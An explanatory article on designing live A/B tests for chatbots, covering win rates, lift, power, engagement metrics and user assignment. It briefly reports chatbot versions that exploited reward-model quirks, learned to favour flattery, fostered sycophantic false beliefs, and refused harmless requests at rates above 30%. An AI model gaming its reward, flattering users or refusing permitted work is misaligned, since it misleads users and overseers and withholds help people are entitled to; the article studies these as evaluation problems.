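# Testing open-domain chatbots on live users: how A/B tests are designed, how many users they need, and what a win shows

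## What a live A/B test is and how it differs from rated conversations

An open-domain chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language on whatever subject its user brings up. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Other chatbots play characters. The app Chai offers bots that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction, and Meta lets people create and share such characters on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. The companies that run these chatbots often replace the language model that writes the replies, and each time they have to decide whether the new version is better than the current one.

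An A/B test randomly assigns real users to two or more versions of a live product and compares their behaviour. Each group of users is called an arm. The control arm gets the current version and the test arm gets the new one. The method long predates today's chatbots and is routine for websites and search engines. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, put the number of Microsoft's A/B tests at 100,000 a year. The alternative is offline evaluation, which assesses a model before real users get it, using benchmarks, paid raters or other models.

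### Why there is no answer key

A program that books train tickets is easy to grade because the user either gets the right ticket or doesn't. Open-domain chat is harder to grade because a user who types "I had a rough day" has set no specific task, and hundreds of different replies would do. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, point out that test collections usually hold only one reference reply for each conversation. Automatic scores such as BLEU count the words a chatbot's reply shares with that reference, so they give a witty answer in different words a low score, and they agree only very weakly with human judgement. Perplexity, another common score, is based on the probability the model assigns to the reference reply. It ignores the replies the model writes, so a change in how the model picks its words can alter people's opinion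 of it but barely affect its perplexity.

Some tests for chatbots have right answers, such as those in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta develops its character chatbots. They ran several of these tests on each version, but only to make sure that the model stayed competent on factual questions. For conversation, there is no agreed list of qualities to grade. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) reviewed 20 papers on open-domain dialogue and found 21 differently worded qualities that human judges had to assess, from fluency to proactivity. Of these, 11 each appeared in only one paper, and eight qualities remained after near-synonyms were merged.

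### Raters who judge and users who chat

Open-domain chat has no answer key, so developers rely on human judgment, and one way to get it is to hire raters. Most of the studies that Finch and Choi surveyed used static evaluation, in which raters read an excerpt of a conversation and assess its last reply. In interactive evaluation, raters chat with the bot themselves and then judge it. Smith and colleagues compared several set-ups, most of them with crowdworkers who played an assigned persona, opened with "Hi!" and stopped after six turns each. For single ratings, a worker talks to one bot, marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting, and finally scores the bot from 1 to 5. These scores shift because people are poor at rating things on an absolute scale, the pool of workers changes, and the first bot a worker meets affects how they score the next. In a side-by-side choice,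 the worker gets two replies to every message, one from each model, and picks the better one. In Acute-Eval, a reader compares two finished conversations and answers a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Developers can reuse old conversations this way, though a reader may find it harder to judge someone else's chat. No single method was the most sensitive for every pair of models.

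In Smith and colleagues' side-by-side task, workers choose between two replies at every turn, and the conversation continues from the one they prefer. Meta's raters make the same kind of choice, but the software then continues with one of the two replies at random, to keep the chat history from favouring either model.

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can type a prompt and compare the answers of two models, so its judges are unpaid visitors. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the platform chooses the two models, the visitor votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and the names appear only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 240,000 votes by early 2024 and good agreement between the crowd and expert raters. Unlike most hired raters, the visitors are real users with their own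 questions. But they are still acting as judges, and they see two versions at once, which users of an ordinary chatbot do not.

In an A/B test, each user talks to one version of the chatbot, usually without comparing it with another. Instead of asking anyone to judge the chatbot, the company records what users do: how many messages they send, whether they ask the bot to try again, and whether they return the next day. Chai Research took this approach in 2023. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argued that human ratings are subjective, expensive and hard to scale, while people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. They measured mean conversation length, the average number of user messages per conversation, and retention, the share of new users who use the product on a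 given day after joining. The people in such a test are the product's intended users, and they use it by choice, but their behaviour is only indirect evidence of quality. A conversation may be long because the user enjoys it or because they have to ask for something three times. Outside researchers also find these experiments hard to repeat because they have neither the product nor its users.

### What random assignment adds

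Recorded behaviour alone does not reveal what caused it. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) give an example in the opening chapter of their textbook on A/B testing. Microsoft Office 365 customers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. This is because heavy users run into more of these problems and also rarely cancel.

Suppose a chatbot app with 10,000 users offers a new model as an option in its settings menu. The users who switch send 40 messages a week, and the others send 15. The new model may be better, or people who explore settings menus may have chatted more to begin with, and it is impossible to tell which from these figures. Now suppose the company instead splits the 10,000 users at random into two arms of 5,000. If 2,000 of the users are heavy users, each arm gets about 1,000 of them, and rarely more than 40 above or below that. Random assignment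 balances age, country, patience and unmeasured traits in the same way. The chatbot is then the only systematic difference between the arms, so a difference in behaviour too large to be chance must come from the chatbot.

Users have to keep the same version from one visit to the next. Both arms also have to run at the same time because many outside influences change with time, as Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) explain in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*. Chai's tests ran at different hours and seasons, so Irvine and colleagues compared each new version only with the control arm of its own test. An A/B test compares whole chatbots, including their speed, so if the new version writes better replies but takes twice as long to write them, the test measures the combined effect.

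### Three results that all count as winning

Announcements of a new chatbot often mention that it beat an older one. "Beat" can refer to any of three quantities, which people often confuse, so each needs its own name.

Win rate is the share of direct comparisons that one system wins. A reported win rate should state who the judges were, because paid raters and visitors to a public website may want different things. It should also state how ties were counted. If the new version gets 45 votes, the old one gets 35, and 20 are ties, the new version has won 45% of all comparisons but 56% of the decided ones.

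Lift is the percentage by which the test arm's average on a metric exceeds the control arm's. If users in the control arm send an average of 20 messages a week and users in the test arm send 21, the lift is 5%. In an A/B test, lift is calculated from users' behaviour, and it is negative when the test arm's average is lower than the control arm's.

The last quantity is also a win rate, but the judge is a reward model, a model trained to predict which response people would prefer or respond well to. Developers give the old and new chatbots the same prompts and count how often the reward model scores the new reply higher. This is fast and cheap because no person has to read the replies. The result depends on the reward model's training data. Meta's main reward model learned from the choices of trained annotators, while Chai's learned from user behaviour, such as whether the user continued the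 conversation.

Nie and colleagues report both reward-model win rates and live A/B results for the versions that Meta deployed after launch, and a version with a high win rate can still do poorly with live users. On prompts from user traffic, the reward models preferred Meta's twelfth version to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, above the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions. In the A/B test, engagement breadth, the average share of periods in which a user is active, rose by 0.05%. Engagement depth, the average amount of use among those who were active at all, fell by 2.9%.

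Votes by human raters have the same limitation. Suppose a chatbot's users send 20 messages a week, and 55% of raters prefer the replies of a new version. The new version might only phrase things a little more gracefully, which raters notice when they see the replies side by side but users who see only one do not. Users then still send 20 messages, a lift of zero. It might instead end its replies with a good question that users answer, which raises the average to 23 messages, a lift of 15%. Or it might give fuller answers, which raters like but which save users a follow-up, so the average drops to 18, a lift of minus 10%. The vote share is 55% in all three cases. Each vote records only which reply a person preferred, not how much they preferred it or what they would do next, so the lift can't be calculated from the vote share. A new version can also produce a live gain without a matching gain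 in votes. For example, a chatbot that remembers last week's conversation may bring people back, but a rater who compares single replies would never see the difference.

### Standard error, confidence interval, significance and power

In an example A/B test with 10,000 users in each arm, the control arm averages 20.0 messages per user a week and the test arm averages 20.9, a lift of 4.5%. Users vary widely in how much they chat, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of that spread, is 30 messages here. A different set of 20,000 users would have produced somewhat different averages, and researchers use statistics to estimate how different.

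The standard error is the typical distance between the average of a sample and the average of the whole population it came from. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, gives the example of blood sugar in 36 people, where the standard deviation is also 30 and the standard error is 30 / 6 = 5. With 10,000 users, a standard deviation of 30 messages gives a standard error of 30 / 100 = 0.3 messages. The difference between the arms is subject to the uncertainty in both averages, so its standard error is the square root of 0.3² + 0.3², about 0.42 messages.

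A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Here it runs from 0.07 to 1.73 messages, or very roughly a lift of between 0.3% and 8.7%. Across many sound experiments, 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference, though any single interval either contains it or does not. Votes have standard errors too. A chatbot that wins 550 of 1,000 votes has a win rate of 55%, with an interval from about 52% to 58%. The preference is therefore probably real, but the votes don't measure lift.

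Statistical significance reduces the same evidence to a yes or no. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions had the same effect and every other assumption of the analysis held. In the example it is about 0.03. By convention, a result is statistically significant when P is 0.05 or less, which corresponds to a 95% interval that excludes zero. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list 25 ways of misreading these terms. The most tempting is to think P = 0.03 means a 3% chance that the new version is no better. A significant difference may also be small or unimportant, and a result that misses the threshold does not show that the versions are equal.

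Power is the probability that a test of a given size finds a statistically significant result when there is a real difference of a stated size. If the true lift in the example is 4.5%, a test with 10,000 users per arm has a power of only about 56%, so it would miss the improvement about 44% of the time. Designers usually aim for 80% power. The smallest true difference that a test would find with that power is its minimum detectable effect, which in this case is a lift of about 6%. Greenland and colleagues calculate that when two tests with 80% power examine the same real effect, there is a 32% chance that only one is significant.

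Significant results from small tests are also likely to be exaggerated, because only a very large observed difference can pass the threshold. In 2023 the marketing researchers Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported that using rounded instead of square elements on a web page raised the click rate by 55%, a statistically significant result from 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with roughly two to three million users each and found lifts of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them significant.

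### From offline evaluation to launch

A company has too few real users to put every idea through an A/B test. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, write that at Meta a readout takes seven days and a typical experiment settles only a handful of the comparisons that teams would like to make. Companies therefore filter ideas with offline evaluation first, but this can mislead them. A raw offline score gave the wrong direction in 31 of the 113 comparisons that the researchers later checked against live results.

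Between January and July 2024, Meta built seven versions of its character chatbots and chose among them with benchmarks, raters, reward models and automatic checks for faults such as needless refusals. Small A/B tests of the second, third and fourth versions showed positive lifts, although the tests had little statistical power and some of the confidence intervals included zero. The team took the consistent direction as enough evidence to launch publicly in July 2024. The rater results were more modest, with the seventh version winning 46.2% of side-by-side comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o. By April 2025 Meta had built eight more versions and tested each one live for seven days, typically with 10% of its traffic in each arm.

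Kohavi and Longbotham recommend starting an A/B test with a small percentage of users, in case the new version has a serious error, and then splitting all users evenly between the versions, which gives the most statistical power. OpenAI likewise ran offline evaluations and then an A/B test with a small number of users before releasing the 2025 GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days.

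## Choosing what to measure

A company running an A/B test has to decide beforehand which numbers to compare. It can use any behaviour recorded in the logs as a metric, but every such metric can improve when the chatbot has not. This can happen in quite different ways.

### Conversation length

Mean conversation length is the quickest to collect:

mean conversation length = number of user messages / number of conversations

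Developers were measuring the length of chatbot conversations before today's language models existed. Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot for casual talk, in China in 2014, and its developers tracked "conversation-turns per session", the average number of turns between user and bot in one sitting. Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, called this the success metric for social chatbots and expected them to average ten turns or more. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, report that XiaoIce's average rose from 5 turns in the first generation to 23 in the fourth, released in August 2016. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in their user study.

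Zhou and colleagues recognized that turns per session can easily be inflated. A bot that keeps answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" may collect extra turns because the user tries again, while a bot that books a ticket efficiently collects few. They expected users to eventually abandon the vague bot and stay with the useful one, so they averaged turns per session over one to six months and considered it alongside the number of active users. Between August 2016 and July 2018, turns per session for their chatbot XiaoIce stayed at 23 while active users grew from 150 million to 660 million, though XiaoIce also opened in India and Indonesia during that time.

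A few very long conversations can dominate the average. Irvine and colleagues counted 531,044 conversations on the Chai app on 25 October 2022. Half had ten messages or fewer, 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. They describe the tail with a power law whose slope is −1.8. If the distribution followed this law without end, it would have no finite average, and the sample average would tend to grow as more conversations were collected. They therefore redefined mean conversation length to cover only conversations of at most 100 messages. This makes the average stable, but it can also make the average fall when conversations get longer. Suppose three conversations in the control arm have 10, 20 and 90 messages, an average of 40. If the new version extends the longest to 120 messages, that conversation is excluded and the average falls to 15. Counting it as 100 messages would have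 given 43.

Average conversation length also depends on where one conversation ends and the next begins. If a user sends 30 messages in one evening with the old version, but 20 in the evening and 20 the next morning with the new one, she has become more active, yet her average conversation has shrunk from 30 messages to 20. Limits on free messages affect the metric too. Chai's data show a spike at 70 messages because free users could send only 70 a day and some used them all in one conversation, so a different limit would change the metric even if the chatbot stayed the same. When Irvine and colleagues delayed every reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

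Long conversations may also come from users the company doesn't particularly want to attract. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, judges sorted users by their main motive. People who came for sexual talk and people who came to provoke the bot had the longest sessions, while those who wanted companionship had the most sessions. The tenth of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, but this is only a correlation. Zo remembered nothing from one day to the next, which may have put off people who had confided in it at length.

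### Regenerated answers and retention

Many chatbots have a button that makes the bot write a different answer. The retry rate is based on how often people press it:

retry rate = replies that the user regenerated at least once / all replies

The retry rate is the share of replies that users regenerate, counting each reply once even if someone regenerates it several times. A lower rate usually means fewer unwanted replies. But users who dislike a reply may instead rephrase the question or close the app, which doesn't count as a retry, so the rate may also fall because dissatisfied users have left. The rate may rise because people writing a story with the bot enjoy seeing several continuations. Moving the retry button to a less visible place would lower the rate even if the replies stayed the same.

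Retention follows people instead of replies. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, another Chai paper, write it as

R(k) = S(k) / N

where N is the number of new users in the arm and S(k) is the number of them who talk to the chatbot on day k. If 10,000 people join and 1,000 of them use the app on day 30, day-30 retention is 10%. If a new version keeps 1,100, retention is 11%, which is one percentage point more and a lift of 10%. The number at the bottom of the fraction is fixed on the day the users join, so nobody can drop out of the calculation by leaving.

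Holidays, advertising and changes to the app also move retention, but they affect both arms of a test alike. A change that comes only with the new version, such as reminder notifications, can mislead, as can a novelty that has worn off by the following month. Retention also ignores how much people use the app on the day it is measured. A user who opens the app on day 30 and types "hi" counts as much as one who talks for three hours, and a loyal weekend user does not count at all if day 30 is a Wednesday. The largest drawback is that the company must keep the same people on the same version for thirty days before it has an answer.

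### Thirty days at Chai

Conversation length would be a convenient substitute for retention if both metrics ranked competing versions in the same order. An experiment that Irvine and colleagues ran in 2023 can be used to check this. Their chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, which they had trained further on novels and other literature. The chatbot drafted four replies to each user message, a small reward model scored them, and the user received the highest-scoring one.

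They trained three such reward models on records of Chai conversations. The continuation model predicted whether the user would carry on with the conversation, the no-retry model predicted whether the user would keep the reply instead of regenerating it, and the combined model predicted whether both would happen. They tested each reward model on a separate group of new users for thirty days, while a control group used the same chatbot without a reward model. They recorded conversation length and retry rate throughout, and checked on twelve days how many of the original users were still active.

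| Reward model | Mean conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
| No-retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Combined | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

All three models beat the control arm on every metric. They rank in the same order by conversation length and retry rate, but in a different order by retention. The continuation model produced by far the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The no-retry model hardly lengthened conversations, but its gain in retention was twice as large. The retry rate did not help distinguish the models, and the one trained specifically to avoid retries reduced them least.

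How much of this could be chance depends on the "±" values, which Irvine and colleagues do not define. If they are standard errors, the 12.6-point gap between the no-retry and continuation models has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which makes it only just significant. The 18.2-point gap between the combined and continuation models is nearly three standard errors wide, while the 5.6-point gap between the combined and no-retry models is smaller than its standard error of 6.4. If the values are instead the half-widths of 95% intervals, the standard errors are about half as large. Both gaps to the continuation model are then clearly significant, but the 5.6-point gap is still not significant.

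The size of the values suggests that they are standard errors. Chai's retention tests put at least 10,000 users in each arm. With 10,000, the standard error would be about this large if some 12% of the control arm were still active on day 30. For 95% intervals to be this narrow, about a third would have to be active, which is a lot for an entertainment app. The calculation is slightly too cautious because all three lifts use the same control arm. Chance error in that arm shifts them together, so the differences among them are somewhat more certain than if each had its own control arm. The continuation model almost certainly retained fewer users than the combined model and probably fewer than the no-retry model. It is unclear whether the combined model or the no-retry model retained more.

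The differences in conversation length are much more certain. The continuation and no-retry models are 20 points apart, and the uncertainty in Chai's other tests of conversation length was mostly between one and three points. So the version that ranked first on conversation length, a quick and precise metric, ranked last on retention, which is slower to measure. Three versions of one chatbot on one app can't establish a general rule, but they show that a longer average conversation does not guarantee better retention. A reward model based on continuation may favour replies that prompt one more message, such as a question or a cliffhanger, over replies that make people want to come back, though the experiment did not examine the chosen replies.

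This mattered for Chai, which normally gave a thirty-day test only to versions that had already set a new record for conversation length. A version with a 3.6% lift would have been unlikely to qualify. The paper's abstract also overstates the link between conversation length and retention. According to the abstract, conversations up to 70% longer translate into a retention gain of more than 30%, but in the thirty-day test, the version with the 30.3% retention gain had conversations only 16.8% longer.

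### Stars and thumbs

Companies can also ask users directly. Chai asks for a rating of one to four stars on 5% of its replies, and Irvine and colleagues compute

S-star rate = ratings of S stars or more / all ratings

Of Chai's ratings, 84.3% were four stars, 10.8% three, 3.1% two and 1.6% one. A metric like this saturates, because even if every rating became a four, the four-star rate could rise by no more than 19%, and a user who already gave four stars cannot show that the next version is better. The few low ratings seem to hold most of the information. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models to predict star ratings and tested them live. A model that predicted three stars or more lengthened conversations by 9.8%, and one that predicted two or more lengthened them by 8.7%. The model that predicted four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, with an uncertainty of 2.5 points either way. Low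 ratings are also scarce. In 100,000 replies Chai would ask for 5,000 ratings, and if one user in five answered, about 47 of the 1,000 ratings would be one or two stars.

Most general-purpose chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the usual metric is the share of ratings that are thumbs-up. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed ChatGPT users and concluded that its feedback buttons encourage simple, frequent comments on how well the system performed. But Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) of Cisco, in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, report that often less than a few percent of interactions receive any feedback. The users who respond are mostly either very pleased or, more often, annoyed. Morandi and Viswanathan cite one system in which 34% of the feedback was positive, although their method estimated that 83% of interactions were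 satisfactory. That example comes from an earlier description of the same method, so it is weak evidence for the exact size of the gap.

Such a gap can arise simply because dissatisfied users are more likely to press a button. Suppose 8,300 of a chatbot's 10,000 conversations go well. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied ones press a button, the company gets 83 thumbs up and 170 thumbs down, so only 33% of the thumbs are positive.

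In an A/B test, this distortion would matter less if it were the same in both arms, but a new version can change who gives feedback. If its warmer tone makes 1.5% of satisfied users respond instead of 1%, the same 8,300 good conversations yield about 125 thumbs up, and the positive share rises from 33% to 42% even though no more conversations went well. Statistical correction removes only part of the bias. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated biased feedback on a public dataset with known quality scores. The plain average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 points, provided that the correction started from rough knowledge of how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. Even a 4-point error is larger than many of the improvements that A/B tests are meant to detect.

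Chai's ratings lean positive while those in Cisco's example lean negative, and the way they were collected may explain part of the difference. Chai asks users to rate a sample of replies in an app they open for fun, whereas users give thumbs ratings unprompted, often because something went wrong.

Nie and colleagues at Meta found further biases when they trained models to predict users' reactions to the company's character chatbots. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early reply that asked for clarification but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so the models learned to score wordy answers above useful clarifying questions. Thumbs-up also clustered at the end of conversations, when the bot was saying thank you or good night, so the models learned to score flattery highly. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied with the purpose of the conversation, for example between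 romantic role-play and image generation, and a model could predict reactions well by recognising the purpose and ignoring the quality of the reply. Reactions also reflected the user's mood from earlier in the conversation. Meta concluded that these signals were unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only as additional scores when selecting training examples.

The same faults affect the raw metric. If a new version says goodbye more warmly, or if more of its users happen to turn to romantic role-play, its share of thumbs-up ratings can rise even if its other replies are unchanged.

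People can also sincerely like replies that serve them badly, which is part of the problem of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. A language model flagged those that could leave users with false beliefs, moral judgements taken from the chatbot, or actions at odds with their own values. The flagged interactions had a higher share of thumbs-up than the rated interactions overall. The share was above average even where users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on the chatbot's advice or judgements in ways they often came to regret. The comparison is observational and can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, but it suggests that ratings reflect how a conversation felt at the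 time.

### Averages that leave people out

Time is another possible measure. Lu and colleagues count a user as engaged at time t if that user interacts with the chatbot within a short interval Δ before or after t:

E(t) = users engaged at time t / all users in the arm

Although the metric is described as average time spent "per visiting user", the formula divides by everyone in the arm, including people who never came back. If E(t) averages 1% over a whole day, the arm's users spent an average of 14.4 minutes each, counting absent users as zero. The result also depends on Δ. With Δ at five minutes, a single message counts as ten minutes of engagement. Ten messages within one minute count as eleven minutes, and ten messages sent ten minutes apart count as a hundred. A chatbot that people consult on and off all afternoon will therefore look far more engaging than one that gives them what they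 need in a quick exchange.

Nie and colleagues give formulas for Meta's engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the share of active periods, averaged over everyone in the arm. If the period is a day, someone who was active on two days of a seven-day test contributes 2/7, and someone who never came contributes zero. Engagement depth is

engagement depth = total amount of use in the arm / users with any use at all

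Only active users count in the denominator of depth, so depth can rise when a worse chatbot drives light users away. Suppose each arm has 1,000 users and use is measured in messages. In the control arm, 200 heavy users send 100 messages each and are active on five days, 400 light users send 5 messages each on a single day, and 400 people send nothing. The new version is slightly worse. The heavy users use it as much as before, but half of the light users never write a message.

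| | Control arm | Test arm |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 200 | 200 |
| Light users | 400 | 200 |
| Users who send nothing | 400 | 600 |
| Total messages | 22,000 | 21,000 |
| Engagement breadth | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| Engagement depth (messages per active user) | 36.7 | 52.5 |
| Messages per assigned user | 22 | 21 |

Depth rises by 43% because the users who pulled the average down are no longer counted in it. No user in the test arm sends more messages than before. Depth can also fall when the new version is better. If it had persuaded 200 of the silent users to send five messages each, the total would have risen to 23,000 messages from 800 active users, and depth would have fallen by 22%.

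The company assigned users to arms at random, but the chatbot then influenced which users were active, so the active users in one arm are no longer comparable with those in the other. Mean conversation length has the same problem, because people who stop having conversations no longer contribute short ones. Ratings have it too, because they include only users who rate. Dividing by everyone assigned to the arm avoids the problem. In the example, messages per assigned user falls from 22 to 21, which is the right direction and a sensible size. Depth is still useful for explaining a result, as long as breadth is reported with it.

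### One primary metric and a few guardrails

A team that records all of these will nearly always find one that went up, so it needs to choose a single primary metric before the test starts and judge the new version by it. A good primary metric counts every assigned user, is hard to raise by annoying people, can change measurably within the time available, and fits the product's purpose. For a companion app, the number of days each assigned user is active over two weeks meets these conditions fairly well, and day-30 retention is better if the company can wait. For a work assistant, conversation length is close to useless because a better answer often ends the conversation sooner. A more reasonable metric is whether people return with their next task the following week.

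Guardrail metrics catch problems that the primary metric might hide. The test is not meant to improve them, but the launch is blocked if they get worse. For a chatbot, natural candidates are the delay before a reply, the retry rate, messages per assigned user, and the share of harmless requests that the bot refuses. Nie and colleagues monitored every version for faults such as needless refusals, preachy replies, stock phrases and departures from a character creator's instructions. They used language models to grade some of these faults and simple rules to count others. On Meta's internal test conversations, needless refusals exceeded 30% in the fifth and sixth versions and fell to around 20% by the fifteenth. Emoji use rose sharply in the eleventh and twelfth, after which the team changed its instructions to annotators.

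Meta also set an upper limit on the reward-model win rate on user prompts. Its twelfth version scored unusually high on this measure but won only 43.7% of the comparisons on internal prompts, and its depth fell in the live test. The developers took the mismatch between the two win rates as a sign that training had exploited the quirks of the reward model. Since then, they have aimed for win rates of about 60% and treated anything above 65% as a warning.

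A guardrail metric needs a numeric limit. Suppose a company will tolerate a loss of up to 2% in messages per assigned user. If a test shows a change of −0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5% to +0.5%, the new version passes because even the low end of the interval is within the limit. If another test shows the same change with an interval from −4% to +3%, the new version should not pass yet, even though this change, like the first, is not statistically significant. A loss of 4% is still compatible with the data, and the company needs more users to rule it out.

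## Assigning users and running the test

After choosing its metrics, a team has to decide whether to randomly assign a chatbot version to each message, each conversation, or each user. This choice matters more for a chatbot than for a web page because a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones.

### Message, conversation or user

Assignment by message gives results fastest. Each time a user writes something, the software picks one of the two versions to answer, so a conversation with 20 user messages yields 20 results instead of one. But a language model writes each reply by continuing the text of the conversation, and about half of the earlier replies now come from the other version. Those replies influence the new one, an effect called carry-over.

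Nie and colleagues ran into carry-over at Meta when they tried to stop training from favouring emojis. They removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, but the average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. This happened because the model copied and amplified the style of earlier turns in its training conversations.

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the influence can be. One model wrote every turn except the last, and a second model wrote the last. The researchers compared the second model's score with its score when it wrote every turn itself. The largest changes on a test of following instructions that pile up over three turns were a gain and a loss. The success rate of the small model GPT-5-nano rose by 13 percentage points when it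 took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that of Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by almost 8 when it took over from GPT-5-nano. Of 72 pairings, 18 differed significantly from no switch, while chance alone would produce about four.

Longer tasks show the same pattern. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model take over programming tasks that a weaker one had begun. The stronger model made up less than half of the difference in quality between the two. It did better when they deleted the weaker model's written record and kept only its changes to the files, so the record itself was a handicap. Neither study used casual conversation, where the size of the effect may differ.

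A little algebra shows what carry-over does to a test. Let d be the gain from having the new version write the current reply, and c the further gain from having it write all the earlier replies too. A launch brings both, d + c. With assignment by message, old and new replies follow the same kind of mixed history, half from each version, so both get about c/2 and the difference between them is

(d + c/2) − c/2 = d

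Suppose the new version opens its replies with a joke. The joke makes users 1 percentage point more likely to answer, but a conversation full of such jokes makes them 3 points less likely. A test that assigns versions by message would show a 1-point gain, even though launching the new version would cause a net loss of 2 points. Assignment by message also cannot measure conversation length, because both versions write replies in the same conversations.

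Assignment by conversation avoids most of this. One version writes all the chatbot's replies in a conversation, so the conversation's length and rating belong to that version. But many chatbots store facts from earlier conversations, so text from one version can reach the other version weeks later. A user's experience with one version can also affect the other's results. Someone who gives up on a bad conversation may start another, be assigned the other version, and add to its conversation count.

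Measuring retention requires assigning each user to a single arm of the test, because if someone has talked to both versions, their return can't be attributed to either one. The usual method is to feed the user's account number and the test's name into a hash function, a formula whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. Users with even outputs go to one arm and users with odd outputs to the other. Including the test's name reshuffles users for each new test, so people who had a poor version last month are split about evenly between the arms.

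| Unit | Text the model continues | Metrics it can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Replies from both versions | Reactions to single replies, without the effect of carry-over |
| Conversation | Replies from one version, unless the chatbot has a memory | Also conversation length and ratings of whole conversations |
| User | Replies from one version, except in chats begun before the test | Also retention and days active |

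### Who takes part, and for how long

Assigning by user still leaves some carry-over at the start, because returning users bring old conversations written by the current version. The new version has to continue that text in the test arm, while the current version continues its own in the control arm, so the comparison is uneven for the first few days. A team can restrict the test to new users, or count only conversations that begin after the start. Khraishi and colleagues recommend logging which model wrote each turn and watching the first replies after a switch, which would show how much the switch matters.

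New users have no old chats or habits, and they are the only users whose retention a company can measure from their first day. But the company knows least about them, and many will leave within days whatever the chatbot does. Returning users often account for most of the traffic, and a company that tests only new users may miss that a new version annoys its regulars. It makes sense to include both groups where the metric allows, label users as new or returning before the test starts, and analyze the two groups separately.

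Both arms have to run over the same period, and their shares of the traffic have to stay constant. Otherwise, the gradual start that Kohavi and Longbotham recommend for safety can produce a false result. Suppose a company gives a new version to 10% of 10,000 users on Friday and to half of another 10,000 on Saturday. The versions are equally good, but Friday's users send 10 messages each and Saturday's send 20. The test arm then has 1,000 Friday users and 5,000 Saturday users, who average 18.3 messages. The control arm has 9,000 and 5,000, who average 13.6. The new version appears to increase messages per user by 35%. The team can avoid this by waiting to count until the shares have reached their final level.

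The size of those shares depends partly on risk. A small arm limits the number of people who meet a faulty version and leaves room for other tests, but the test takes longer to produce a clear result. The test should run for a whole number of weeks if possible, since people chat differently at weekends.

### Logging exposure and checking group sizes

Some users assigned to the test arm never open the chatbot during the test. Including them dilutes the comparison because the new version cannot affect them, so teams usually analyse only the users who had contact with the chatbot. The event that counts as contact must happen in both arms, before the versions can differ. Sending a first message is a good choice. If teams instead counted receiving a first reply, and the new version was slower, some people would leave before the reply arrived and be missing from the test arm's figures. Users who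 have had contact stay in the analysis even if they never return. Nie and colleagues probably mean this by "cumulative exposure logging", a term they do not define.

The same rule applies when the new model fails and the old one answers in its place. The user still belongs to the test arm, because a full launch would have the same failures.

A simple check catches many mistakes of this kind. If the team planned to split users evenly, the two arms should be about equal in size, and an unexpected difference means that assignment or logging has gone wrong. This is a sample ratio mismatch. The usual tool is the chi-square test, which compares the observed number of users in each arm with the expected number, the total multiplied by the planned share:

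χ² = sum over the arms of (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose a test with a planned 50/50 split logs 50,600 users in the control arm and 49,400 in the test arm. The expected number is 50,000 each, so

χ² = 600² / 50,000 + 600² / 50,000 = 7.2 + 7.2 = 14.4

For two arms, a χ² of 14.4 corresponds to a P value of about 0.00015. Microsoft flags a test when P is below 0.0005, which corresponds to a χ² above about 12.1, so this test fails the check. The result depends on the number of users as well as the percentages. With 1,000 users split in the same proportions, 506 to 494, χ² is 0.144 and P is 0.70, which is not unusual.

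A gap of 1,200 users in 100,000 can matter because the missing people are seldom typical. If they are impatient users who would have sent one message each, and everyone else in both arms averages 20, losing them raises the test arm's average from 19.55 to 20. That 2.3% increase is about the size of several of the lifts that Meta reported for its new models.

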